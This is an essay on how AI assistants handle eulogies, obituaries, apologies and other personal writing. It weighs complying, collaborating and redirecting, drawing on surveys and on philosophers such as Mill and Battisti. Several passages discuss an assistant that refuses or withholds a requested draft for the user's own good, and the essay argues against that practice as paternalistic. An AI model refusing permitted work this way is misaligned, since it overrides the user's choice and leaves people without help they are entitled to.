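# How AI assistants should handle grief writing and other personal writing requests

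## What is being asked when someone wants a eulogy written

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write for them, and some of what they request is personal: eulogies (speeches in honor of a dead person, usually given at the funeral), obituaries, condolence notes, wedding vows, apologies, and letters to someone who has died. An assistant can produce a passable version of any of these in seconds. People disagree about whether it should, because part of the value of some of these texts may lie in writing them oneself. The debate draws on research into grief, studies of how people respond to messages written with AI, and an old philosophical argument about when anyone may overrule a person's choice for that person's own good.

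Suppose a woman whose mother died on Sunday asks a chatbot on Tuesday for a eulogy to read at the funeral on Thursday. Her one-sentence request leaves out her mother's name, whether the two of them got on, and whether she has already tried to write the speech and given up.

An assistant that *complies* writes the speech straight away. Its reply starts with a line of condolence, followed by a speech of about five hundred words. The speech opens with something like "Thank you all for being here. Mom had a gift for making people feel at home," and leaves gaps for the mother's name and a story or two. The reply ends with an offer to make the speech shorter or warmer.

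An assistant that *collaborates* asks for material before it drafts: "I'm so sorry. What would people on Thursday recognize as so like her, maybe a habit, a saying, or something she always burned? You can send it in any order and I'll help you shape it." The daughter supplies the memories and chooses which to use, and the assistant keeps as much of her wording as it can.

An assistant that *redirects* encourages her to write the speech herself: "You might try writing the first page yourself, even if it's rough. You could start with the last ordinary day you spent together." In the mildest version, the assistant suggests this once and offers a draft in the same message. In the strictest, it won't provide a draft and offers only to read hers.

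Existing products combine elements of complying and collaborating. End of Life University's *Create Meaningful Eulogies with TreulogyAI's AI Tool* (2026) describes Treulogy, a tool for eulogies and obituaries that works only from the stories mourners type in and lets several relatives contribute. CelebrateAlly, a program for weddings and birthdays as well as deaths, asks anyone who wants an obituary 110 questions, including some about the dead person's mannerisms and idea of a perfect day, according to the Deseret News. General chatbots can also work this way if the user tells them to, as one bereaved daughter did in a case Good Morning America reported in 2023. A questionnaire alone falls short of collaboration because it gathers facts but may give the person no say in which story is central to the speech or what is left out.

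### Product value and process value

The daughter's request involves two kinds of value. *Product value* is the worth of the finished text, whoever wrote it. On Thursday she needs a five-minute speech that she can get through aloud, that is true to her mother, and that suits the people in the room. *Process value* is the worth of writing the text oneself, either to the writer or to the relationship the text serves. Here that might be what she would gain from spending two evenings working out what her mother was like, or what it would mean to her family to know she had done it.

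Product value covers more than polish, and an instant draft can be poor even when judged only as a product. Muir's *The rise of the robot eulogisers* quotes lines from AI eulogy services, including one about a dead person with "a magnetic personality" and another about someone who played life's cards "with courage, humour and love." These sentences fit almost anyone, as one would expect from a system given almost no information about the person. Invention is a worse fault. When the Deseret News columnist asked ChatGPT for a mock obituary of herself, it included a motto that she had supposedly repeated all her life but had never used. Even setting her grief aside, there is reason to ask the daughter some questions before drafting, because the assistant lacks the facts.

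Amato (2026) makes the bluntest case for process value in *The Profession That Cannot Be Automated*, an essay in the magazine of the National Funeral Directors Association, the American trade body: "If we outsource the obituary, we outsource the listening it necessitates." Amato is worried about funeral homes that write on a family's behalf, but the concern also applies to a daughter who would otherwise have phoned her aunt for stories. It also suggests that much of the value comes before the writing starts. According to the Deseret News, an obituary can take a funeral home six hours or more, three of them meeting the family and three writing. Software that drafts from the notes of that meeting saves the three hours of writing without reducing the listening. Amato's objection is much stronger when the meeting is cut too.

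The two values are easiest to distinguish in texts that have almost none of one of them. A death notice gives a name, two dates, and the time and place of the service. Readers need it to be correct and to appear before the funeral. Hardly anyone would think the family had lost something because software or a newspaper clerk put it together. A letter to a dead parent that the writer means to burn or keep in a drawer has no reader to inform or console. Any good it does comes from writing it, so a finished letter from an assistant is of very little use.

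Most personal texts matter to some degree both as a product and as a process. These are separate measures, so a text can score high on both or low on both. The eulogy is a hard case because it scores high on both. It has an audience and a fixed time, and writing it may also be the daughter's one chance that week to sit down and think about her mother.

An obituary seems closer to a death notice, because it needs dates, places and the names of survivors, and because newspapers and relatives will keep it as a record. Amato would place it closer to a eulogy, because it is often the first public statement of how a family wants to talk about the death. Each view is right about some obituaries. Families also differ over whether an obituary should be formal, include jokes or speak plainly about an addiction.

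The process of writing a condolence note matters mainly for the relationship between the writer and the recipient. The note is short and its phrases are conventional, but a widow may value that somebody stopped and thought of her. How much this matters surely depends on who is writing. It matters less in a card from the accounts department than in a letter from her oldest friend.

Couples have married for centuries in words that a church or a registrar supplied, so borrowed language does not spoil a wedding vow. But when a couple announce that they have written their own vows, the guests and the partner take the wording as evidence of thought. An apology depends more heavily on the work behind it. To write one properly, a person has to work out what they did and why it hurt, and someone who skips that step can send a graceful text without having understood either. A diary is like the unsent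 letter, except that its author may reread it.

Lizzie Post, an etiquette writer, draws a coarser boundary. In *I'm Writing a Friend's Eulogy. Can I Use AI?*, she groups eulogies, vows, personal letters and thank-you notes together as poorly suited to a chatbot, though she allows help with structure and examples if the writer adds memories and reworks the result. This is sensible advice for a nervous speaker but too broad as a rule for assistants, because an assistant that treated a thank-you note and a eulogy alike would be tiresome about the note or careless about the eulogy.

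Process value is also harder for an assistant to protect than product value. The daughter can see if her speech is flat and ask for another, but she may never find out that writing it herself would have done her good. An assistant that tries to protect this good has to act on a guess about her, which raises the problem of paternalism, or interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Autonomy is a person's capacity, and on most accounts also their right, to run their own life by their own judgment. Asking for her mother's name before drafting doesn't interfere with her choice, because the speech needs the name. Refusing to draft the speech because she would be better off writing it herself is plainly paternalistic, even if the refusal is kindly worded.

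### How common the practice is

Good figures exist for AI and writing in general, but few exist for grief texts. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences found that 44% of American adults had used AI to revise a text, based on a survey that the research organization NORC ran in January 2026. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 American adults that April, 41% said they used AI tools at least rarely to help them write. Twenty percent had used AI to write an email to someone, and 52% said they would not consider it. YouGov's published list of tasks did not include eulogies or obituaries.

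In the same poll, 22% of people who write with AI had used it for entire documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14% (about 6% of all adults) for entire ones that they sent unedited. The share who sent unedited text was 8% in YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a poll from the previous August, but each percentage is based on a few hundred people, so this is weak evidence of an increase. More people may be willing to let AI write for them unchecked than already do. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot*, a report on a June 2026 poll, 28% said they definitely or probably would let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without oversight.

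Usage records also support this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that 8% of messages in a sample running to July 2025 asked for a piece of personal writing or communication. A larger share, 10.6%, asked ChatGPT to edit or critique text the user supplied. The 8% includes routine emails, and eulogies can only be a small part of it. Even a small part of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of people, though, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts its users at more than a billion and still lists writing among the three leading uses.

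The only direct figures on grief come from Use.AI, a company that sells access to several chatbots through one interface. *More people are turning to AI for help with grief* (2026) reports that, of 2,184 adults surveyed, 29% had used AI to help draft a condolence message, 24% to structure a memorial post or personal tribute, and 21% for journal-style reflections on grief or trauma that they did not mean to share. The last figure is striking because private reflections are the texts where a finished product is least useful. These figures are hard to reconcile with YouGov's. If only a fifth of American adults have ever had AI write an email, it is unlikely that nearly a third of adults have had its help with condolences. In its announcement, Use.AI does not explain how it found its respondents. If most of them were already chatbot users, the figures may be fair for that group but much too high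 for the public.

Mourners can also get AI-written text through a funeral home, without using a chatbot themselves. Funeral directors increasingly ask relatives whether they would prefer AI to write the obituary, according to a *Washington Post* report by Drew Harwell quoted by FlowingData (2025). Passare, which makes funeral-home software, told Harwell that its tool had written tens of thousands of obituaries across the United States in the past few years. This count, too, comes from a vendor, and it is small compared with the roughly three million American deaths each year, though Passare is only one supplier.

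The potential demand is far larger. Kopczynski and Defort (2026), in *NFDA First Look*, report that 77.4% of 1,181 Americans aged 40 and over had published an obituary, and that more than 82% would publish one. Their sample came from an online panel, whose members tend to be wealthier and more comfortable online than the average American, and the figures count obituaries regardless of how they were written. Some people now prepare their own obituaries. Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (October 2026) featured an 80-year-old woman who had asked the chatbot to write hers.

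In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 57% of adults said they never write journal entries. An assistant that urges the daughter to write about her mother, in a week when she also has to choose a coffin, may well be proposing something she has not done since school.

Asking for a eulogy is different from using a chatbot that imitates the dead, because the mourner wants a text rather than someone to talk to. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes how startups now build such chatbots from a person's emails, photos and voice recordings.

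### Where the three views part

Hardly anyone argues that an assistant should take the same approach to every text, whether that is complying, collaborating or redirecting. Defenders of the three approaches disagree on four questions about eulogies and many other texts that have both kinds of value.

- **Does writing help the bereaved?** If composing a few pages eases grief, the daughter gives something up when software does it for her. If it makes no difference that anyone can detect, the case for redirecting her has to rest on what the speech means to other people.
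- **What does AI help do to the writer?** She might read out a drafted speech and feel that it said what she could not, or she might stand there with the sense of delivering someone else's lines. It may matter a good deal whether the memories in it were hers.
- **What do recipients mind?** The mourners on Thursday may care only that they recognize her mother in the speech. They may also feel cheated if they learn how it came about, and the partner who hears the vows or the friend who gets the apology may feel it more.
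- **Who decides?** Suppose the evidence did favor writing the speech herself. It would still be open whether an assistant she has asked for a eulogy has any business acting on that evidence against her stated wish, two days before the funeral.

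## The case for writing what the person asks for

People who think the assistant should simply write the eulogy usually start by arguing that the decision is the daughter's, since she is an adult, the dead woman was her mother, and the request harms nobody. They add that help matters a great deal to her that week, that mourners borrowed words long before there were computers, and that she can grieve in ways other than writing.

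### The mourner's own business

The classic argument for leaving the decision to her comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argues that almost nobody else cares as much about a person's well-being as that person does, and that even "the most ordinary man or woman" knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders who overrule someone therefore have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and outsiders are as likely as not to misapply even the true ones to an individual case. Mill later adds that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, or at least endurable.

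This argument applies well to mourning. The daughter knows whether she said what she needed to say in the hospital, and whether writing calms her or makes her feel she is back at school. She may have spent Monday night going through photographs with her brother and not want to do it again alone. The assistant has only one sentence from her. "Writing is good for the bereaved" is the kind of general presumption Mill had in mind, and even if it were true on average, it would be weak evidence about what would help her. A Deseret News columnist (2025) reached the same conclusion, writing that whether to use AI for an obituary is a question "only family members can answer."

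Mill was also wary of custom. He says other people's customs are some evidence of what has worked for them, but their experience may be narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not suit someone with a different character. The expectation that a son or daughter will write a speech is one such custom, and it is far from universal. The Catholic funeral Mass, for instance, officially has a homily instead of a eulogy. A daughter who writes her own speech because a chatbot told her mourners should is not obviously using more judgment than one who considers everything she has to do that week and decides to delegate the speech.

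The chapter of *On Liberty* on individuality also has a passage that could be used against instant drafting. Mill imagines automatons that could build houses, fight battles and even have "prayers said, by machinery," and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange living men and women for them. He argues that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He would probably have hoped that the daughter wrote the speech herself. He might well have told her so, since he thought people should press advice on one another more freely than politeness allowed. But he opposed deciding for someone in matters that concern only that person, where "he himself is the final judge."

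Mill's argument doesn't give her a right to the assistant's labor. He was arguing against laws and the pressure of public opinion, and a chatbot that declines to draft a speech neither punishes her nor stops her from using a different one. But his point that she is the best judge of her own good still applies. If the only reason to withhold the draft is her own good, the assistant's designers are putting a guess about her ahead of what she has said she wants. The argument also doesn't cover what she may owe to other people. If she has a duty to her family, or to her mother, to write the speech herself, she still has that duty even if she is the best judge of her own good.

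### Help when writing is hardest

Most people write very few eulogies, and they write them while grieving. A daughter might have two days to write one, with a funeral to arrange and probably not much sleep. If she is also dyslexic, or has to speak to the congregation in a language she learned at forty, she may not be able to give a speech at all unless the assistant drafts it.

*ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* (Zahn, 2023) describes Tori McCun, a 31-year-old data specialist in New York whose father died suddenly that June. She said grief and stress had weakened her resolve to write a eulogy, so she turned to ChatGPT, although her three sisters had misgivings. She had it ask her questions about her father, then gave it her own and her siblings' memories to use in a draft. After some fine-tuning, she delivered the speech and received a glowing response.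 Five months after the death, her sisters were still uneasy about how she had written it.

Jeff Fargo, a 55-year-old in Nevada, was lying in bed crying two days after his mother's death when he opened ChatGPT for help with her obituary, according to the opening of Drew Harwell's *Washington Post* report, reposted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2025). Her friends had been asking about an obituary, but he had not been able to gather his thoughts to write one, according to ITC.ua's retelling of the report. He typed for nearly an hour about her life, saying that she had been a single mother in a male-dominated world, that she never got the credit she was owed, and that people loved her. Seconds later, ChatGPT gave him condolences and a short passage describing her as an avid golfer known for her "kindness and love of dogs." Her community's newspaper published it, and her friends said it captured her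 beautifully.

Jebar King, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, was the writer in his family, so it was his job to write his grandmother's obituary. QOSHE's *Using ChatGPT to write an email?* (2025), a copy of the first part of a Vox report, quotes his reaction: "there's no way I can do this." He had never written an obituary and didn't know where to start. At the time, he was using ChatGPT for grocery lists and budgets. He told it that his grandmother was a retired nurse who loved bowling and had a lot of grandchildren, and it gave him a draft. He changed some of the language, added details and revised it with his mother. About two years later, he still thought the obituary was beautiful and said it "didn't matter that it was from ChatGPT."

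These three people were willing to talk to reporters, so their satisfaction is little evidence of how often this goes well. Their methods are more informative. McCun asked to be interviewed by the AI, Fargo typed for an hour, and King rewrote the draft with his mother. None of them sent one sentence and used the result as it was. The stories are good evidence that help can get someone unstuck, but much weaker evidence for drafting as soon as someone asks.

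Easy drafting might also change who gets remembered in print. Alice MacLachlan, a philosopher at York University in Toronto who works on the ethics of apology, told Zahn that she liked the idea of sharing the power of language "more equitably." An essay in *The Baffler*, quoted by Current (2023), grants that obituary tools could bring more everyday people into the obituary pages, but warns that language models tend to reproduce the biases of old obituaries, such as venerating work and fixating on "notable" achievements. Fargo's case suggests that blandness is also a risk. He had typed that his mother never got the credit she was owed, but the phrase the *Post* quoted from the result was about kindness and dogs.

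### Other people's words

People have long used words written by others for personal occasions. In a letter to his brother in November of 54 BC, the Roman orator Cicero mentioned attending a young man's funeral where the father delivered a eulogy Cicero had written. In the ninth century, officials at Dunhuang in northwestern China kept a model letter of apology for guests who had got drunk at dinner. The guest copied it out, filled in the host's name and signed it. Scribes under the arches of the Plaza de Santo Domingo in Mexico City have written love letters for customers since the nineteenth century. Henry Cole, a London civil servant with more Christmas letters than he could answer, commissioned a printed card in 1843, and printed sympathy cards later served the same purpose for condolences. VICE's *AI Is Now Writing Obituaries* calls chatbots "the new greeting cards" as a criticism, but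 few people think worse of a neighbor who sends a card with a verse in it.

Funerals have relied on words written by others more than most occasions have. The burial service in the Church of England's Book of Common Prayer consists of set texts and has no eulogy. When there was a tribute, a minister often gave it, sometimes for a person they had barely met. Civil celebrants, who lead non-religious ceremonies and became common in Australia from the 1970s, write and deliver tributes for a fee. Funeral directors have long written obituaries, and a contributor to the funeral-trade magazine Thanos (2023) named this as the funeral world's equivalent of students using ChatGPT for their essays.

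*ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, an essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center at DePauw University in Indiana, argues that the difference between these human ghostwriters and an AI matters less than it seems. It starts with a letter that Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write to its students after the 2023 shooting at Michigan State University. Vanderbilt apologized when people objected. The essay then considers a teenager who gets his mother to write his apology and a university that pays a freelancer to express its sympathy. The recipients could reasonably be disappointed in these cases too. Even a love letter that the sender wrote alone would annoy most people if it was reused from an earlier relationship. The essay concludes that the problem is "emotional outsourcing," its name for avoiding an emotional task by giving it to someone or something outside the relationship.

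This is weaker support for complying than it first appears. It refutes the idea that words from a machine are uniquely bad, but only by extending the complaint to freelancers and scribes. The essay does reject one version of the complaint, the dislike of formulas. It argues that social scripts are unavoidable and that a taboo on using them openly is hard on neurodivergent people, who may find explicit scripts easier. It also allows that outsourcing could be a mercy to someone for whom thinking about grief would stir up past trauma, and that getting help may be an act of care when a person can't express what the recipient deserves.

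The precedents also differ in how open they were about who wrote the words. Everyone at a funeral knows that the minister wrote the sermon, and the recipient of a card can see that the verse is printed. Cicero's speech and the scribe's love letters were presented as another person's words. If the daughter reads a drafted eulogy as her own, her case is closer to the speech and the letters, so the long history of ministers and cards does less to justify it.

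### Where the grieving happens

VICE's writer objects that the pain and pressure of finding the words may be "the whole point," and describes working through the death of a dog by writing in a paper notebook. Defenders of complying can answer that the daughter may do this work outside the drafting. Fargo said he "emptied my soul into the prompt," and an hour of typing about his mother through tears looks a lot like what his critics wanted him to do. McCun had to ask her siblings for stories. Melissa Buckley, a business owner, told Zahn that using ChatGPT for a wedding message to her stepson wasn't a shortcut, because she had put in the thought by supplying the specifics. The daughter will also have to say the words aloud on Thursday, which for many people is the hardest part.

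Nearly everyone who publishes an opinion on this subject writes for a living, including the VICE writer and Muir, a journalist, and they may overrate writing as a way to grieve. Muir concedes that not everyone writes easily and that handing over the task can be a relief. He worries that a eulogy may be meant as a chance for its author to reflect on their own relationship with the dead. But someone can also reflect while telling stories to an aunt, or while deciding which stories the eulogy has to keep.

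How well this answer works depends on how much the person contributes. A daughter who sends one sentence and gets five hundred words back has not yet recalled anything. Reading the draft may prompt her to start remembering, because a wrong line can jog her memory ("she would never have said that"). But she may also just fill in the name and print it.

### What a celebrant does first

A good celebrant usually sits down with the family, asks what the person who died was like, and lets the family correct the text, rather than working from the request alone. If human ghostwriters are the precedent, they seem to support collaborating. Sellers of AI help have drawn the same lesson, as their questionnaires show. Andrea Lynch, who sells eulogy-writing kits, told Zahn that she regards AI as an aid and advises clients to work their own speech patterns into the draft.

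Defenders of complying reply that a celebrant has to ask questions first because a second version takes hours of work, whereas an assistant can write a draft with gaps, put its questions underneath, and redo the whole thing in seconds. The daughter may also have spent Tuesday morning answering a funeral director's questions and have no patience for more. The prayer book and the printed card worked without any interview.

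The last reply is weak for a eulogy, which should be about one particular woman. The other replies show that the questions can come after the draft, but the speech won't be good unless she answers them. Even then, the draft may contain invented details. According to ITC.ua, the *Washington Post* found that CelebrateAlly's generator made up details even when it had complete information. Someone who knew her mother has to read the draft before Thursday, but none of these problems is a reason to refuse to write it.

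### Requests made in shock

Mill says his argument assumes a person in a fit state to choose. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, he discusses someone about to cross a dangerous bridge. If the danger is only a possibility, others should warn the person and then let them cross, unless they are a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. Two days after her mother's death, the daughter might be in such a state, and a year later she may wish she had asked for something different.

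But in the same two days she will choose a coffin, sign contracts and decide whom to invite, and nobody suggests taking those decisions away from her because she is grieving. It would be odd to trust her with them but not with the speech. Shock is also part of why she needs help, and she could just as easily regret standing up with nothing to read.

The few people whose later views are on record did not change their minds. About two years later, King was still content. Fargo is already planning to use ChatGPT for his father's obituary, while his father is alive and there is no deadline. Donna Guthrie, the 80-year-old whose story Marketplace told, asked for her own obituary some months after her brother's death, when she had started wondering how people might remember her. This evidence is thin, but it shows that people also make such requests in calmer moments.

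The daughter can also change her mind on Wednesday and throw the draft away, or write her mother a private letter next month, but she can't have the funeral again. The harder objection to answer is that once she has a decent draft, she may never start her own. Mill recommended a warning when a danger is possible but not certain. Here, the assistant could add a single line under the draft suggesting that she might like to write the opening herself.

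## The case for encouraging people to write it themselves

People who favor redirecting want the assistant to suggest that the daughter write the eulogy herself before it offers a draft, and some would have it offer no draft at all. They think a suggestion below a finished draft comes too late, because the assistant has already decided how to portray her mother and how to open the speech. They make four separate arguments: writing a eulogy has a value that the finished text can't provide, people owe some words to others in person, searching for words can be a way of loving the dead, and the ability to do it fades without practice. All four could hold even if writing did nothing to ease her grief.

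### What a finished speech can't supply

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, had a midlife crisis at 35, when publishing papers and teaching students had started to feel hollow. In *Life Is Hard*, he attributes this to caring too much about projects. A project such as earning a promotion is *telic*, meaning that it aims at an end state, so the satisfaction is always either still to come or already over. An *atelic* activity has no end state. Going for a walk is atelic, unlike walking home. Spending time with friends is also atelic, since you can't "complete the project of hanging out with your friends," as Setiya told MIT News.

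Writing a eulogy is a telic activity, meaning that it aims at an endpoint. The daughter needs the speech by Thursday and will be done with it that night. But telic activities usually have atelic counterparts, as the philosopher Michael Ridge (2022) points out in a review of Setiya's *Midlife*. Thinking about philosophy, which has no endpoint, is the counterpart of writing a philosophy book. Similarly, the counterpart of writing the eulogy is thinking about her mother, which the daughter will never finish. If an assistant writes the speech, she may lose an occasion to do that, though she may also think about her mother plenty at other times, such as in the car. Setiya grants that results matter too, and his advice to value atelic activities was meant for people worn out by accomplishments, not for someone with a funeral in two days.

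*Games and the Art of Agency* (C. Thi Nguyen, 2019) begins with Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Marathon runners, for example, want to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there. Some players want to win, or want what winning brings. Others take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which Nguyen calls *striving play*. Nguyen gives the example of playing racquetball with a spouse. If a professional offered free lessons to Nguyen alone, Nguyen would have reason to refuse because the couple would no longer be evenly matched. Someone who mainly wanted to win would accept.

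The same test works on the eulogy. Suppose someone offers the daughter a free speech that is better than she could write. If she would turn it down, part of what she wants is to have struggled with it herself. If she would take it with relief, she wants the speech. Neither answer is foolish. Wanting to write it herself fits what Ridge calls "impure" striving, in which a person values the end but also takes it up partly for the sake of the activity. It can't be pure striving, because a pure striver sees no value in the goal itself, and people who write eulogies care about the speech. Nguyen describes a party game that shows the difference, in which people with paper bags on their heads stumble around trying to pull off one another's bags, and failing is the best part.

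Philosophers disagree about how far striving carries over from games to the rest of life. Elisabeth Camp thinks it is common outside games, since people take up knitting or cooking for health or company. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are distinctive in how they control which reasons carry over between the game and ordinary life. A eulogy isn't separated from ordinary life in this way, since a daughter who gives a bad one does so in front of her mother's friends.

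Striving also has to be voluntary. A traveler who walks because a taxi driver refused to take him isn't striving the way a marathon runner is, because the runner chose to run. An assistant can tell the daughter that the struggle to write might be worth it, but if it refuses to write for her, the struggle is no longer one she chose, and she loses the good that comes from choosing it.

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that achievements are valuable because they are difficult. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may have no value in itself, as with being on top of Everest, and someone who gets there by helicopter has achieved very little. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. Bradford holds that doing difficult things is good because it exercises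 the will, and that using characteristic human capacities such as will and reason is part of living well.

An instant draft is like the helicopter. If the daughter hasn't written anything longer than an email in years, two honest pages this week would be an achievement even if they were clumsy, and she might be proud of them for decades. But suppose her brother speaks in public for a living and writes a fine tribute in twenty minutes. By Bradford's definition he has hardly achieved anything, yet nobody at the funeral would value his tribute less. Difficulty can't be the main reason a family wants to hear from its own members. Bradford also doesn't tell people to seek difficulty whenever they can. Washing clothes on a washboard is difficult, but most people have better uses for their time. Obligations to other people often outweigh the value of an achievement, and the daughter has many obligations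 to meet before Thursday.

### Words owed in person

Achievement and struggle benefit the daughter herself, so she can choose to forgo them. She has less freedom if she owes the words to someone else. The fullest argument that people sometimes owe others words they wrote themselves is Davide Battisti's *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025).

Battisti imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, looks over the replies it generates and sends them. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have, and the couple make up. Many people will still feel that Jamie did something wrong.

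Battisti considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. The first is that Jamie hid the use of ChatGPT, but Kia could be just as unhappy after a full confession. The second is that Jamie was lazy, but some people apologize well with hardly any effort and wrong nobody by it. The third is that Jamie didn't care enough about the relationship, but a person who distrusts their own words and looks for help may care a great deal.

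Battisti's alternative starts from the fact that people choose a particular partner. What they learn about each other creates intimacy and trust, which give rise to duties. Some of these duties are *outcome-based*. A partner who agreed to mow the lawn but is terrible at it can pay a gardener, and nobody has grounds for complaint. But if the other partner's sister dies, paying a psychologist to comfort her doesn't fulfill the duty. The psychologist may well be better at it, but she wants comfort from the person she is with. Battisti calls this second kind of duty an *authenticity-based obligation*, a category that includes consoling a loved one, resolving a dispute and asking for forgiveness.

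To fulfill such an obligation, a person has to act with *second-person authenticity*, which has two conditions:

- The person must be the author of the act, which means going through the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about.
- The act must fit the person their partner has come to know, with the habits of thinking, behaving and reacting that they have shown in the relationship.

It is "second-person" because the partner judges it from what they have seen, and nobody has to search themselves for a true self. Jamie fails the authorship condition, and probably fails the other one too, since the messages were beyond what Jamie could have written. A model that had read all the couple's old messages might get the style right, but Jamie still wouldn't have thought through the apology.

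Battisti gives no fixed list of these duties. They depend on what the two people reasonably expect of each other, so helping a partner study for an exam may be a chore in one couple and a personal duty in another. Battisti is clearer about which kinds of help are acceptable. Having a chatbot write the messages breaches the duty, even if the sender reviews them. Using it to translate, correct typos or check whether a passage might come across badly is acceptable. So is talking to it beforehand to understand one's own feelings, provided that it asks questions and doesn't dictate. The same standard applies to human helpers, so having a friend supply the exact wording is also a problem. Battisti worries more about AI because it is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse.

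Andrea Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, defends an intermediate case in which Jamie keeps refining the prompt, edits the replies, and may find words for something Jamie couldn't say before. Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, agrees that this could show commitment if Jamie is open about it, but denies that it fulfills the duty, because Kia can't tell which parts are Jamie's. At best, Kia can postpone judgment and see whether Jamie learns to apologize better.

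This reply is the weakest step in the argument. If the problem is that Kia can't see Jamie's share of the work, Jamie can show her the whole exchange. The problem might instead be that Jamie did too little of the thinking, but that depends on how much Jamie did, and heavy rewriting might be enough. Still, Kia's difficulty is real. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people find messages labeled as AI-assisted less revealing of the sender's moral character.

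Battisti's argument applies best to apologies between partners, and would apply next best to a condolence letter to a close friend or vows that a couple promised to write themselves. It applies less well to the eulogy. If the daughter feels that she owes it to her mother, her mother can no longer recognize her in it. Her family can, but families expect different things. Tori McCun's sisters had misgivings about ChatGPT's part in their father's eulogy, while another family might be grateful that anyone spoke. Battisti's approach gives some weight to expectations like the sisters'.

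Battisti also makes a point against Lavazza that could reassure the daughter. Kant held that people have a duty only to do what they can, so Jamie owes Kia the apology Jamie is capable of, not the more eloquent one ChatGPT could produce. Likewise, if the daughter owes anyone a speech in her own words, she owes only the speech she can manage, and a few plain sentences may be enough. If she can't write one this week, she doesn't owe anyone a speech of her own.

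### Searching for words as an act of love

A better argument for writing the eulogy herself is her duty to her mother. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard wrote a chapter of *Works of Love* (1847) on the duty to recollect the dead. In *On the Distinction between Recollection and Remembrance*, Gordon Marino (2024) argues that recollecting is more than remembering because it is active and requires inwardness from the living person. Kierkegaard calls recollecting the dead "a work of the most unselfish love" (quoted in IAI News) because the dead can't repay anyone.

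Writing is one way to do this work. Setiya argues that people in trouble often need acknowledgment more than advice, and that acknowledging them involves paying attention and "finding the right words." He is talking about the living, but writing about someone who has died can be a similar kind of acknowledgment. Suppose the daughter writes that her mother was generous, then sees that the word isn't quite right. Her mother gave things away all the time but hated to be thanked. Maybe she was proud, or maybe she had grown up owing people money. The daughter spends an hour thinking about her mother to find a more accurate word, and understands her better as a result. If she had been given a finished draft that said "generous," she might not have questioned it.

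For eulogies, this is the strongest of the four arguments. It explains what she could lose even if the draft were excellent and nobody in the room minded. It assumes, plausibly, that people who get a draft think less closely about the dead than people who start from a blank page, but neither Kierkegaard nor Setiya offers evidence for this.

She could also give her mother this attention without writing, for example by arguing with her brother over the word "generous". Kierkegaard meant something inward that goes on for years without reward, so a speech written on a deadline for a full church is an odd example, and a private letter would be closer.

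### Practice for the next loss

If the daughter's father is still alive, she may have another eulogy to write. Mill's comparison with muscles suggests that she will find it harder if she never practices. Evandro Cunha (2025) goes further in *A Perishable Ability?*, suggesting that people's ability to write could shrink considerably or even disappear if machines do most of the writing. People might go on reading, but perhaps only professional writers would keep up the skill of writing.

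Cunha's main precedent is Linear B, a script that palace officials in Greece used from about 1500 to 1200 BC. When the palaces collapsed, the script fell out of use, and the Aegean had no writing until people there adopted the alphabet centuries later. This shows that a society can lose writing, but not that convenience would cause the loss. Linear B was mainly for administrative records and disappeared along with the administration. No device had taken over the scribes' work, so Cunha's forecast about chatbots is conjecture.

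This argument is also weaker for eulogies than for shorter texts. Most people write so few eulogies that they have little skill to lose, and one speech is poor practice for another fifteen years later. If a skill does fade, it is more likely to be the general skill of working out what they feel and telling someone, which people practice in apologies, birthday cards and notes to friends. Jeff Fargo's plan to use ChatGPT for his father's obituary as well as his mother's shows that the habit can carry over from one death to the next, but not that his writing has got worse. Help might even teach people something, as Lavazza hopes it would teach Jamie. Even if the daughter does need practice, the week she has to write a eulogy is a bad time to get it.

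### How far an assistant can go

An assistant can redirect the daughter in milder or stricter ways, which differ mostly in what she has to do to get a draft.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What she must do to get a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Remark after the draft | Writes the speech and adds that she might like to write the opening herself | Nothing |
| Suggestion before the draft | Starts with that idea, then gives the draft or offers it | Nothing, or say yes |
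| Exercise in place of the draft | Asks her to write for ten minutes about the last ordinary day with her mother | Ask again |
| Refusal | Offers only to read what she writes | Go elsewhere |

Any of the four arguments can justify suggesting, after the draft, that the user write the piece herself, because this takes only a few seconds to read. The argument from attention favors making the suggestion first, before the assistant's words replace her own. That would be silly for a death notice, but it is reasonable for a eulogy, a condolence letter from a close friend or an apology, as long as she can get the draft by replying with one word.

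Offering an exercise instead of a draft suits unsent letters and diary entries, where the finished text matters little. Someone who asks for either may get more from a good first question than from a finished page. The assistant should still write the letter if the person asks again, since they may want to see what one looks like or find it comforting to read. An apology to a partner is a closer call, because the partner still needs to receive something. For Thursday's eulogy, an exercise makes sense only if the daughter has said she would like to write it herself, since it would otherwise use up her limited time.

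None of the arguments justifies a refusal. Nobody can make the effort for her by cornering her, and her other obligations may well outweigh the achievement. Attention that a chatbot forces her to give does nothing for her mother, and she can practice on something other than a funeral. A refusal also may not get her to write, since she can open another chatbot, copy a speech from a website, or stand up on Thursday with nothing prepared.

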